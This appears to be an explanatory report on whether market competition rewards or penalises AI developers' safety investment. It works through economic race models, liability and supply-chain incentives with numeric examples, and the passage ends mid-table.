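# Do safety-focused AI developers earn less? Market incentives and unsafe AI systems

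## The argument that the market rewards capability over safety

OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) are among the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and they compete for the same consumers, businesses and governments. Each also devotes money, staff time and computing power to keeping its systems from doing harm. According to a common argument in AI governance, this spending puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Customers pay for capability, or how well a system does the tasks they want done, and they tend to stay with whoever delivers it first. A developer that delays a system for more testing therefore earns less, and less careful rivals determine how fast the industry moves. Anthropic's founders have argued the reverse, that safer systems sell better. If they are right, caution may spread without a law requiring it; otherwise,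 a careful company has to accept lower earnings or become less careful.

Part of the disagreement arises because "safety" covers two different goods. Buyer-side safety protects whoever pays for the system, for instance against errors, leaked data or harmful advice. Third-party safety protects people outside the sale, such as the victim of a fraud that a chatbot helped to write, or a country's population in a catastrophe. Harm to these people is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who neither make nor buy a product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is an early and careful version of the argument, written by three researchers then affiliated with OpenAI. It gives the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault. Bad brakes endanger both the driver, who bought the car and will care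 about them, and pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase.

### Four claims

The argument combines four claims, and each could be true in one market and false in another:

1. Safety is costly.
2. Buyers pay mainly for performance.
3. Being first pays.
4. Much of the harm falls on others.

Safety cost, in the broad sense, is everything a developer gives up for safety. Askell and colleagues include testing, cleaning up data and research into a system's likely effects, as well as losses that never appear in a budget. A speed limit on a self-driving car makes it safer but less useful. A company that refuses to build a facial recognition product because governments might abuse it gives up all the revenue from that product. Some safety work also makes a system better at its job, which weakens the argument. Askell and colleagues allow for this, because their argument requires only that a dollar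 spent on safety speeds up development less than a dollar spent elsewhere.

The claim about buyers is not obvious, because in the standard economics of product safety, buyers who know how dangerous a product is will refuse it or pay less for it, and a company that sells dangerous products also loses its reputation. But this requires informed buyers. An airline passenger cannot inspect the software that flies the plane, and a company that licenses a large AI model is in much the same position. If buyers cannot tell how safe a product is, their willingness to pay (the most they would give for it) cannot rise with its safety. They could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor way to learn about irreversible failures. Even a perfectly informed buyer may still decline to pay for protection that benefits only strangers.

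A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from releasing before rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, trace it to several mechanisms in AI:

- **Data from users.** People who use a system leave behind prompts, corrections and preferences. The developer trains on them, the system improves, and the better system draws in more users.
- **AI that speeds up its own development.** Models now do part of the programming behind the next model, so the company with the best model in-house can build its successor sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that this process "is starting to happen across the industry", as Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported.
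- **Switching costs.** A customer who has built a system into daily work, or whose AI assistant has learned their habits, loses time and personalisation by leaving.

Costs also favor the company with the leading model. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the evidence by 96 experts, gives an estimated cost of $40 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and a few cents for a single query. The leading company can therefore serve a very large market cheaply, while the runner-up has to recover a similar training cost from the remaining customers.

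This claim faces serious objections. Companies that enter second can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. Askell and colleagues cite work finding that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and say their first-mover assumption may not hold for AI. Choi and colleagues likewise cite research in which the data loop is weak, because rivals can get similar data or because extra data soon stops helping. A Fortune profile of Anthropic describes an industry in which performance rankings can change overnight and market gains can quickly disappear. A lead that lasts a few weeks is worth less, but a company that wants to stay ahead has to keep releasing models and debate each month of testing again with every new one.

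As an example of harm to people other than the buyer, Askell and colleagues point to software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which courts buy and whose biases harm defendants. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent, which harm the victim at no expense to the developer. Liability could make developers pay for the harm they cause. But it is often hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the company that built an application on the model, and the user. Courts also cannot collect more than a company owns, so companies have too little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

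Together, the four claims imply a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do, until all are less safe than they would have jointly chosen to be. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and cut theirs too. The firms may end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back, but no one gains by holding back alone. The opposite claim is that there is a race to the top, in which one firm's visible safety pushes its rivals to match it.

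Drug companies also want to reach the market early, yet such a collapse is uncommon in their industry. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and buyers already penalize drug makers for their failures. Whether AI developers face similar penalties is therefore an empirical question, and the answer differs by type of harm.

### When safety pays

For a company that cares only about profit, a safety measure pays when

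extra revenue + avoided liability > direct cost + margin lost to delay.

The extra revenue is the safety premium, meaning the higher price, additional sales or cheaper funding a developer gains because its system is safer, or because people believe it is. Avoided liability is the expected harm the measure removes, multiplied by the share of it the company would have had to pay. Margin is the revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

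A hypothetical developer has a new model ready and is considering one more month of testing. The testing would cost $100 million, and the delay would cost another $200 million in margin. The testing would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $500 million. The developer expects to bear a tenth of the harm, so it would spend $300 million for an expected benefit of $50 million, leaving it $250 million worse off.

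Society gives up at most $300 million to avoid $500 million of expected harm, a gain of at least $200 million. The gain is larger if some of the developer's lost margin moves to a competitor. This calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting a month for a better system, which would reduce the gain. For the developer to break even on testing, buyers would have to pay $250 million more for the tested model than for the untested one, and they have no self-interested reason to do so if the people at risk are strangers to them.

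Now suppose that the developer bears all the harm. Testing saves it $500 million and costs it $300 million. It comes out $200 million ahead and runs the test without any help from buyers. The switch happens at a share of 60%, where avoided liability just equals the cost. Other changes to the example give other answers:

| Situation | Developer's gain from testing | Developer's cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
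| It bears a tenth of the harm | $50m | $300m | −$250m |
| It bears all the harm | $500m | $300m | +$200m |
| It bears a tenth, and delay costs it nothing | $50m | $100m | −$50m |
| It owes damages for all the harm but has only $10bn | $100m | $300m | −$200m |
| The harm falls on buyers, who know the risk and pay to remove it | up to $500m | $300m | up to +$200m |

In the third row there is no first-mover advantage, and testing still loses money. The last row restores the full advantage, yet testing can be profitable because the people at risk are also the buyers. With these numbers, who bears the harm matters more than the value of speed. The argument may therefore fail for safety that protects buyers and hold for safety that protects third parties, even within the same company at the same time.

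The 1% is the least certain number in the example, because nobody can measure such a probability well. Askell and colleagues warn that a company too confident in its system will spend too little on safety even under perfect incentives. If the developer's managers put the chance at 0.1%, they will estimate their expected cost under full liability at $50 million and skip the test.

### Pessimists and optimists

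Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. They treat companies as purely profit-seeking, but say that real ones are not. Later writers have been less cautious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that where speed is decisive, competitive pressure "systematically" undermines investment in safety, and all companies end up investing less in it than they would prefer. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, whom Choi and colleagues quote, described "a race to the bottom that must be stopped".

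Some of the pessimists have worked inside the companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Singh. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said on resigning that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Former employees know these companies' priorities better than outsiders do, but their remarks concern pace and priorities and are little evidence of what customers would pay for.

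Anthropic is the main proponent of the optimistic view that the market will reward safety. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" its president, Daniela Amodei, has said, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Her brother, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports. He concedes in a profile reposted on Readwise that "you can't really fight the market head-on", but hopes to start a race to the top by example.

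These statements come from people with a commercial interest, and they are most true of safety that protects the buyer. Customers don't want a model that leaks their files, but that doesn't mean they will pay to protect people they will never meet. Dario Amodei himself sounds much closer to the pessimists about that kind of harm. He told an interviewer in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder, Fortune (2026) reported. In September he warned that competition between companies could worsen the dangers of AI, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

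Anthropic's prospectus, the document it prepared for investors before selling shares to the public, contains support for both sides of this argument. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic said it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, but also warned that the returns on safety spending are unclear and said that new models drive usage and therefore revenue. Lawyers have reason to list every doubt in a prospectus, so the warning is weaker evidence than the statement about new models, which describes how the business works. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, thinks the race to the top is "colliding with what the company has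 actually become". Anthropic's fast growth does not show that the market rewards safety, since its customers may have come for capability.

### What each kind of evidence can show

For a long time, neither side had much evidence. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* states that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". Bengio reasons from economic theory and from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin margins sometimes cut corners on safety. He adds that the risk of a damaged reputation could give companies a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. A year later, Bengio and colleagues list competition, harm to third parties and unclear liability under "market failures", and write that a company which delays a release for testing risks losing customers to less cautious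 rivals. They found limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run. Their passage on market failures gives no figure for how much safety costs or earns a developer.

The existing evidence addresses different parts of the break-even condition. Economic models can show which assumptions are enough to produce a race to the bottom, and some reach a different result. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives a result in which competing firms that build on an AI model invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the model's supplier may invest too little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive created by the contest itself from the harm that racers impose on others. The size of the effects in any economic model depends on the values used as inputs.

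Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing and holding the rest constant, but their subjects, unlike a company's board, play for small sums or choose between products on a screen. Measurements of computing power, delay and lost usefulness supply the cost side of the condition. Sales, prices and valuations bear on the revenue side, though the safer model a buyer picks is often also the more capable one, and sales records don't show which quality the buyer paid for. Individual business cases can prove that customers have left over a safety rule, or that an unsafe feature brought in money before it led to lawsuits, but not how often this happens. The record of release decisions comes closest to answering the question, because developers made those choices with their own revenue at stake, but it shows only managers' beliefs about how the market would treat them, which may have been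 mistaken.

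## Economic models of a race to be first

The claim that firms race to the bottom is about how they respond to one another, so researchers have tried to model it as a game. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and researchers have built on its model or disputed it in many later models of the AI race.

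### Trading safety for speed

Each team in the model has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its speed is its skill minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call "enmity". For a company, e is the share of the prize it loses when a competitor builds safe AI first. At e = 0 the company does equally well whoever builds safe AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

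Suppose the teams know each other's skill. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it has to work out what the runner-up would do:

1. The leader keeps safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by giving up enough safety to make up the lead, which means going just below s − lead.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − lead to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its own AI turns out safe.
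3. Conceding is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s and the loser then gets 1 − e.
4. The runner-up concedes if s(1 − e) is at least s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e.

The leader picks the highest safety that meets this condition, so s = min(1, lead/e). This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.1 and e = 0.5, the leader keeps safety of only 0.2. The runner-up could overtake with safety of 0.1, which would be worth 0.1, but conceding is also worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If e is 0.2, the leader keeps safety of 0.5 with the same lead, and the runner-up's two options are both worth 0.4. Making second place less painful cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%, with no change in the teams' skills.

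To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's skill at random. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when skill varies over the same range as safety, from 0 to 1:

| Teams | e | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge of the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous because the worst risks arise when two teams are nearly level and know it. More teams also increase the danger in both columns. When everyone's skill is known, this is because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. The exception is that when each team knows only its own skill, extra competitors can reduce the risk, because only the less skilled teams cut corners and they are less likely to win against a larger field.

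The percentages depend on arbitrary units and are not forecasts. The useful part is the ratio lead/e. When an industry's rankings change quickly, leads are small, which is bad for safety in this model. But e is probably low too, because this month's runner-up still has customers and may lead next month. The model doesn't show which effect is larger. It also covers only a single race and leaves out customers who might prefer the safer product.

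### Why more firms can mean more risk

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the human level. Each firm divides a budget of money, chips and staff between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

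As more firms enter, each one devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Even if the industry's total stock of chips and researchers stays the same, more of it goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and doom is more likely.

There is also a critical number of firms below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, the risk is so large that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

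A hypothetical case shows that this is consistent with self-interest. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if it is safe and costs every firm $100 billion if it isn't, and the chance of disaster is 60% whoever builds it. Winning is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −$20 billion. Losing is worth −$60 billion, because the loser faces the same risk of disaster with no chance at the prize. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each firm is $40 billion better off winning than losing. With fewer firms and more money going to safety, the chance of disaster might be 30%, and winning would be worth $40 billion.

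This would explain why AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the thing they warn about, which puzzles many people. It would also explain why some of them ask for regulation. A rule that binds every company frees each one from having to keep up with the others, so a company can want the rule for its own benefit, as Bueno de Mesquita says in the Harris account.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses when the number of firms passes the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because the firms can spend on both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry, which roughly describes the most advanced part of the AI industry.

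Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. A year earlier, one of the three authors had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival once it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be stable. In both models, going from one firm to two is dangerous, but whether a fifth or sixth developer adds to the danger depends on how the modeller describes the race. That result seems too fragile to base merger policy on.

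### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival to try

AGI is an unusual product on which to base a theory of markets, since it arrives once and may end the market. Choi and colleagues, cited above on first-mover advantages, study the more ordinary decision of whether to release a system now or test it first. Their model has two periods and two firms, each with a finished system that may be unsafe.

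A firm that releases its system in the first period learns whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A firm that waits can test its system before release. The test never wrongly identifies a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. The firms' risks are correlated because AI systems resemble one another, so one firm's accident is evidence about the safety of the other's system. A firm that was alone in the market in the first period, and whose system proved safe, keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

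The following example uses their formulas. A safe system earns $100 million a period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it $100 million. The chance that the systems are unsafe is 55%, both are safe or neither is, and testing catches every unsafe system. Releasing untested loses $10 million on average in the first period (0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100), so the two firms together do best by waiting. The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars:

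| Early entrant's later market share | Both wait | Both release early | It alone releases early | It alone waits | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 26 | 9 | Both release early |
| 70% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 18 | Both wait |

At 80%, releasing early is the better choice whatever the rival does, and each firm ends up with $17.5 million when it could have had $22.5 million. This is a true race to the bottom, with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, a firm will wait if it trusts its rival to wait, but it will release early if it expects the rival to, because waiting alone would leave it with $13.5 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. The firms could escape it by convincing each other that they will wait, which wouldn't work at 80%. At 60%, the first-mover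 advantage is too small to start a race.

A race is more likely when the safety of the two firms' systems is correlated. If the firms build their systems in similar ways, then when one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, and the firm that enters first will later have to share the market. A head start is therefore worth more than it would be if the rival were less likely to enter.

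Competition can also make firms wait too long. Suppose that tests catch only 80% of unsafe systems, the chance of being unsafe is 60%, and an early entrant later keeps 60% of the market. The firms can then learn something from a real release that they can't learn from their tests. If both release early, each expects $10 million, against $9.2 million if both wait. But if only one releases early, it expects only $4 million, while its rival expects $16 million because it can learn from the release without taking the risk. So both wait, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry. In the version of their model with equal weight on both periods and a liability equal to the profit from a safe system, the race to the bottom appears when the risk is moderate and excessive waiting when it is higher. Once the chance of being unsafe passes about 73%, there is no distortion, because neither firm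 wants to release early anyway.

These comparisons use the firms' joint profit, so "insufficient" means insufficient for the firms. Society may prefer the delay if much of the harm falls on outsiders. Choi and colleagues also find that competition can cause premature release even when the law sets liability at the level that would give a monopolist the right incentives.

The economic model assumes that a firm can withdraw a bad system with no further damage. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but not an AI system whose weights anyone can download or one that its developer can no longer control.

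### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the incentive created by the prize and the effect of shared harm. In the model, three labs each divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Moving more slowly gives safety research more time to accumulate but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

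In the main scenario, the three racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule set the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

Gan compares the two cases by asking how much a further month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. He measures danger as a running total of monthly risk, in which a total of 12% corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worth accepting if it takes 0.25% off the total, just enough to compensate for getting the money later. A racing lab demands 8.3%, or 33 times as much. That figure is made up of:

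- 0.25% for the wait itself, as under the common rule;
- 0.50% because a lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and leaves the other two labs' losses out;
- 7.5% because arriving sooner improves its odds of winning the commercial prize.

Gan calculates the 7.5%, which makes the prize look overwhelmingly important, as a residual. The calculation takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that racing labs devote half of their computing power to research, and solves for the strength of contest that would make them do so. It can't measure how hard real labs compete, but it does establish that impatience and shared harm alone could not produce a race that fast at that level of danger.

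His second way of dividing the blame among the causes is to remove them one at a time and measure how much of the gap in catastrophe risk closes. The result depends on the order of removal because the causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger, for example, responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

| Share of the gap due to the contest | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
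|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of risk, shared harm explains slightly more than the prize does. Below a risk of about 12%, the calculation no longer works, because no amount of competition would make labs choose the assumed speed. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10%, though Gan reasonably replies that his number should be higher because it assumes that the fast and dangerous period happens.

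Both models show some race to the top, in which one company's caution leads its rivals to slow down. The effect is weak in Gan's model. If one of the three labs slows all the way to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. The effect also depends on the size of the prize. Near the starting point, a smaller prize would make rivals speed up when one lab holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are fairly hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to caution, since its competitors slow down in response in their model.

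In Gan's other result, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power makes the labs race harder, and they put all of the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk falls to 54%, whereas the same safety share under a common rule on speed would bring it to about 4%. The labs readily abandon their customers because the model's payoffs include no revenue from them, but a real company that did this would run out of money.

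### Developers would suffer in a catastrophe too

The people who run AI companies and their shareholders would be among the victims of a global catastrophe. This might seem to solve the problem for the worst harms, since a company can't ignore its own destruction the way it can ignore the victim of a fraud.

The models above already allow for this. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster in the Armstrong model leaves every firm with nothing. The runner-up concedes only because overtaking would mean taking a bigger risk with its own future. But fear of disaster restrains it only to the extent that it prefers a rival's safe success to a catastrophe. At e = 1 it has no such preference and will take almost any risk to win.

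Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. Two players are about to have AGI. V is its value, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss that each player suffers if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, then

- deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I;
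- letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − π)D.

The D term appears in both lines, so it cancels. A player deploys first whenever πV is greater than I.

If V is 100, I is 10, the chance of safety is 80% and D is 500, deploying is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, while letting the rival deploy is worth −100. The player therefore deploys at an expected loss. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the figures are −130 and −200, so the advantage of going first is still 70. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region without changing players' behavior, and doubling D raises the upper limit to 262.5.

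Concern about safety can make the race worse. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first also reduces its expected loss by a tenth of D, or 50 in the example. It would then deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to be the one to deploy, and each player may believe it is the more careful one.

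The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the comparison Tan sets up. Both lines describe a world in which somebody deploys now, with the same chance of safety. Waiting can't lower the risk because the rival will go ahead regardless. But in the model safety improves with time, so if holding back led the rival to hold back too, D would return to the calculation and a large enough D would stop the race. Tan acknowledges this when he contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the expected cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes the choice once it is under way. His players are also mainly countries, for whom losing means military domination by the other side, whereas companies that sell subscriptions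 have less at stake in coming second.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer's restraint changes what its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this question in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms keep improving their technology, and a disaster would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. The risk ends only when both firms have stopped. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning from what it has already built.

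If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of technology. At some point, another month of development might raise a firm's profits by 2% if its rival had already stopped, but add a 3% chance of losing everything. A firm whose rival stopped at that point would stop too. The rival knows this, so it can stop first without fear that the other will carry on, and neither goes further. The risk of shared ruin does restrain the firms in this case, although they may still go further than a monopolist would.

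The result depends on good information and trust. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each may race forever because stopping alone gains it nothing, and disaster is eventually certain. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh mention that in January 2026 both Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. In this model, such statements are believable but useless until the companies can check on one another.

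Even a developer that fully counts its own losses from a catastrophe leaves out almost everyone else's. In Tan's two-player model, each player weighs only its own loss, D, out of a joint loss of 2D. In the real world, a company's losses would be a tiny fraction of the total, so sharing in a catastrophe gives it some reason to be careful, but far less than the rest of the population would want.

### How much depends on a single winner

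Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both assume a race to be first to a single prize. In the Armstrong model, the incentive to cut safety weakens quickly if the loser keeps a good share of the value. Once e, the share a team loses if a rival wins, is no larger than the leader's lead, the leader chooses complete safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues build in the belief that being first to AGI is enormously valuable, so their results carry over to ordinary product releases only where that belief also applies.

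Tan describes his race as winner-takes-all, but the suicide region depends more on the assumption that a rival is about to deploy in any case. In the example above, the region would close only if the loser received about 48% of the value. If the winner received 60% and the loser 40%, most of the region would remain.

The other models don't require a single winner. In Choi and colleagues' model, a market that splits 80/20 produces a race to the bottom, but a 60/40 split does not with the numbers used here. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits throughout and can still race to ruin. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three arrive together. Halving the strength of the contest lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and awarding the prize by lottery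 lowers it to 12%.

The first-mover advantage is probably closer to the mild end of these ranges for chatbots and coding tools, because several companies sell them at once and customers can switch. It would be much larger if self-improving AI gave one company a lead that nobody could close. The race models are therefore more convincing about that kind of race than about whether a company should test a new chatbot for another four weeks before releasing it.

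The models also largely leave out buyers. Only Choi and colleagues mention a reward for safety, noting that the early entrant's extra market share can also be read as a premium for safety, since a system that has survived a period in use has proved safe. But if customers pay for a proven record, and a firm can get one only by releasing its system, this premium gives the firm another reason to release early.

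## Economic models of buyers, suppliers and liability

Profit alone can give a developer reason to invest in safety when accidents cost its customers money. Tsoy models a common case in which a developer rents its AI model to companies that build it into their own products. In his example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine, while the developer loses nothing directly.

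### How much safety a client buys

The game has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each client bargains with the developer separately over the fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients compete for customers.

Training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Let k be the total safety training behind a client's system, on a scale where 1 is the developer's model with no extra safety work. If the developer adds nothing, the client picks the k that minimises its accident losses plus its training bill:

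bA/k^β + λ(k − 1)

- **b** is the accident penalty: what preventable accidents cost the client per unit of output when k is 1.
- **A** is the profit the client loses when its cost per unit rises by one. It is larger for a client that sells more.
- **β** is how quickly accidents fall with training. At β = 1, doubling k halves them.
- **λ** is the price of one unit of training.

The client stops when another unit of training saves exactly what it costs, which gives

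k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

With β = 1, k is the square root of bA/λ. Suppose preventable accidents would cost a client $100,000 without extra training, and a unit of training costs $1,000. Then k is 10. The client buys 9 units for $9,000, and its accident losses fall to $10,000. If a regulator quadruples the penalty, k doubles to 20 and accidents halve. Cutting accidents to a tenth of their original level would take a penalty 100 times the original. If training is less effective, with β = 0.5, quadrupling the penalty reduces accidents by only 37%.

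Nobody in this example values safety for its own sake. The clients only need to bear the cost of accidents and know how far training reduces them. The formula holds approximately when accident costs are small compared with the clients' margins.

### Why competing clients may invest more than they would jointly choose

A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. When deciding how much to invest, it considers its own gain but not its rivals' losses. Each client therefore invests more than it would if they all agreed on the level that maximised their joint profit.

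By Tsoy's formulas, if five clients sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), a cut in costs is worth 3.7 times as much to the client that makes it as to the industry. With β = 1, each client's safety level is 1.9 times the level that would maximise joint profit. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, and it happens because safety lowers a client's costs.

The extra investment is excessive from the industry's point of view. A wider measure, which Tsoy calls market welfare, also counts the benefit consumers get from the product. On that measure, the five clients' safety level is about 9% too high, while two competing clients always invest too little. More competition doesn't necessarily bring more safety. Going from two clients to five lowers each one's safety level by about a fifth, because each sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per unit.

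### Why the developer may invest too little

The developer in this model does not pay for accidents, but it has a reason to invest in safety because clients will pay a higher fee for a safer system. That incentive is weakened because the developer pays the full cost of training but gets only part of the benefit through bargaining.

Suppose that the developer gets half of the benefit, charges a flat subscription, and provides training whose value to each client grows with the square root of the amount, so that 100 units count as 10. The developer then does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the clients still add some of their own. The clients would together pay for more, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has chosen how much training to do. Charging by the amount of text processed weakens the developer's incentive further, because the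 fee raises the cost of every sale and clients sell less.

The shortfall mostly wastes money, because each client repeats work that the developer could have done once for all of them. If clients want a safety level of 10 and the developer's training supplies 4, each client adds 6. If it supplies only 2, each adds 8, and the accident rate is the same. Safety rises above the clients' chosen level only if the developer alone supplies more than 10, which becomes more likely as it gains clients.

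Tsoy also sketches a market with several developers, in which competition lowers fees but leaves safety levels unchanged. This result is not strong evidence against the common argument that competition reduces safety, because the model has no release dates or first-mover advantage, so developers have no reason to hurry. The model also assumes that more safety training never makes a system less useful.

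The model covers frequent, limited errors, such as toxic or wrong answers, and excludes catastrophic risk. In the main analysis, harm to consumers matters only if it leads to a fine for the client or damages its reputation. An appendix includes the rest of that harm, and doing so could raise or lower the best level of safety. More training prevents accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper, so people use it more and suffer more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

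### When a weak rule lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a similar supply chain and reach a less comfortable result. A developer first brings a model to some level of safety, and a specialist company then improves it for a particular use. In the simplest version, the income from the product equals its final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. The table applies their formulas to a case in which the two split the income equally:

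| Rule | Developer reaches | Specialist reaches | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

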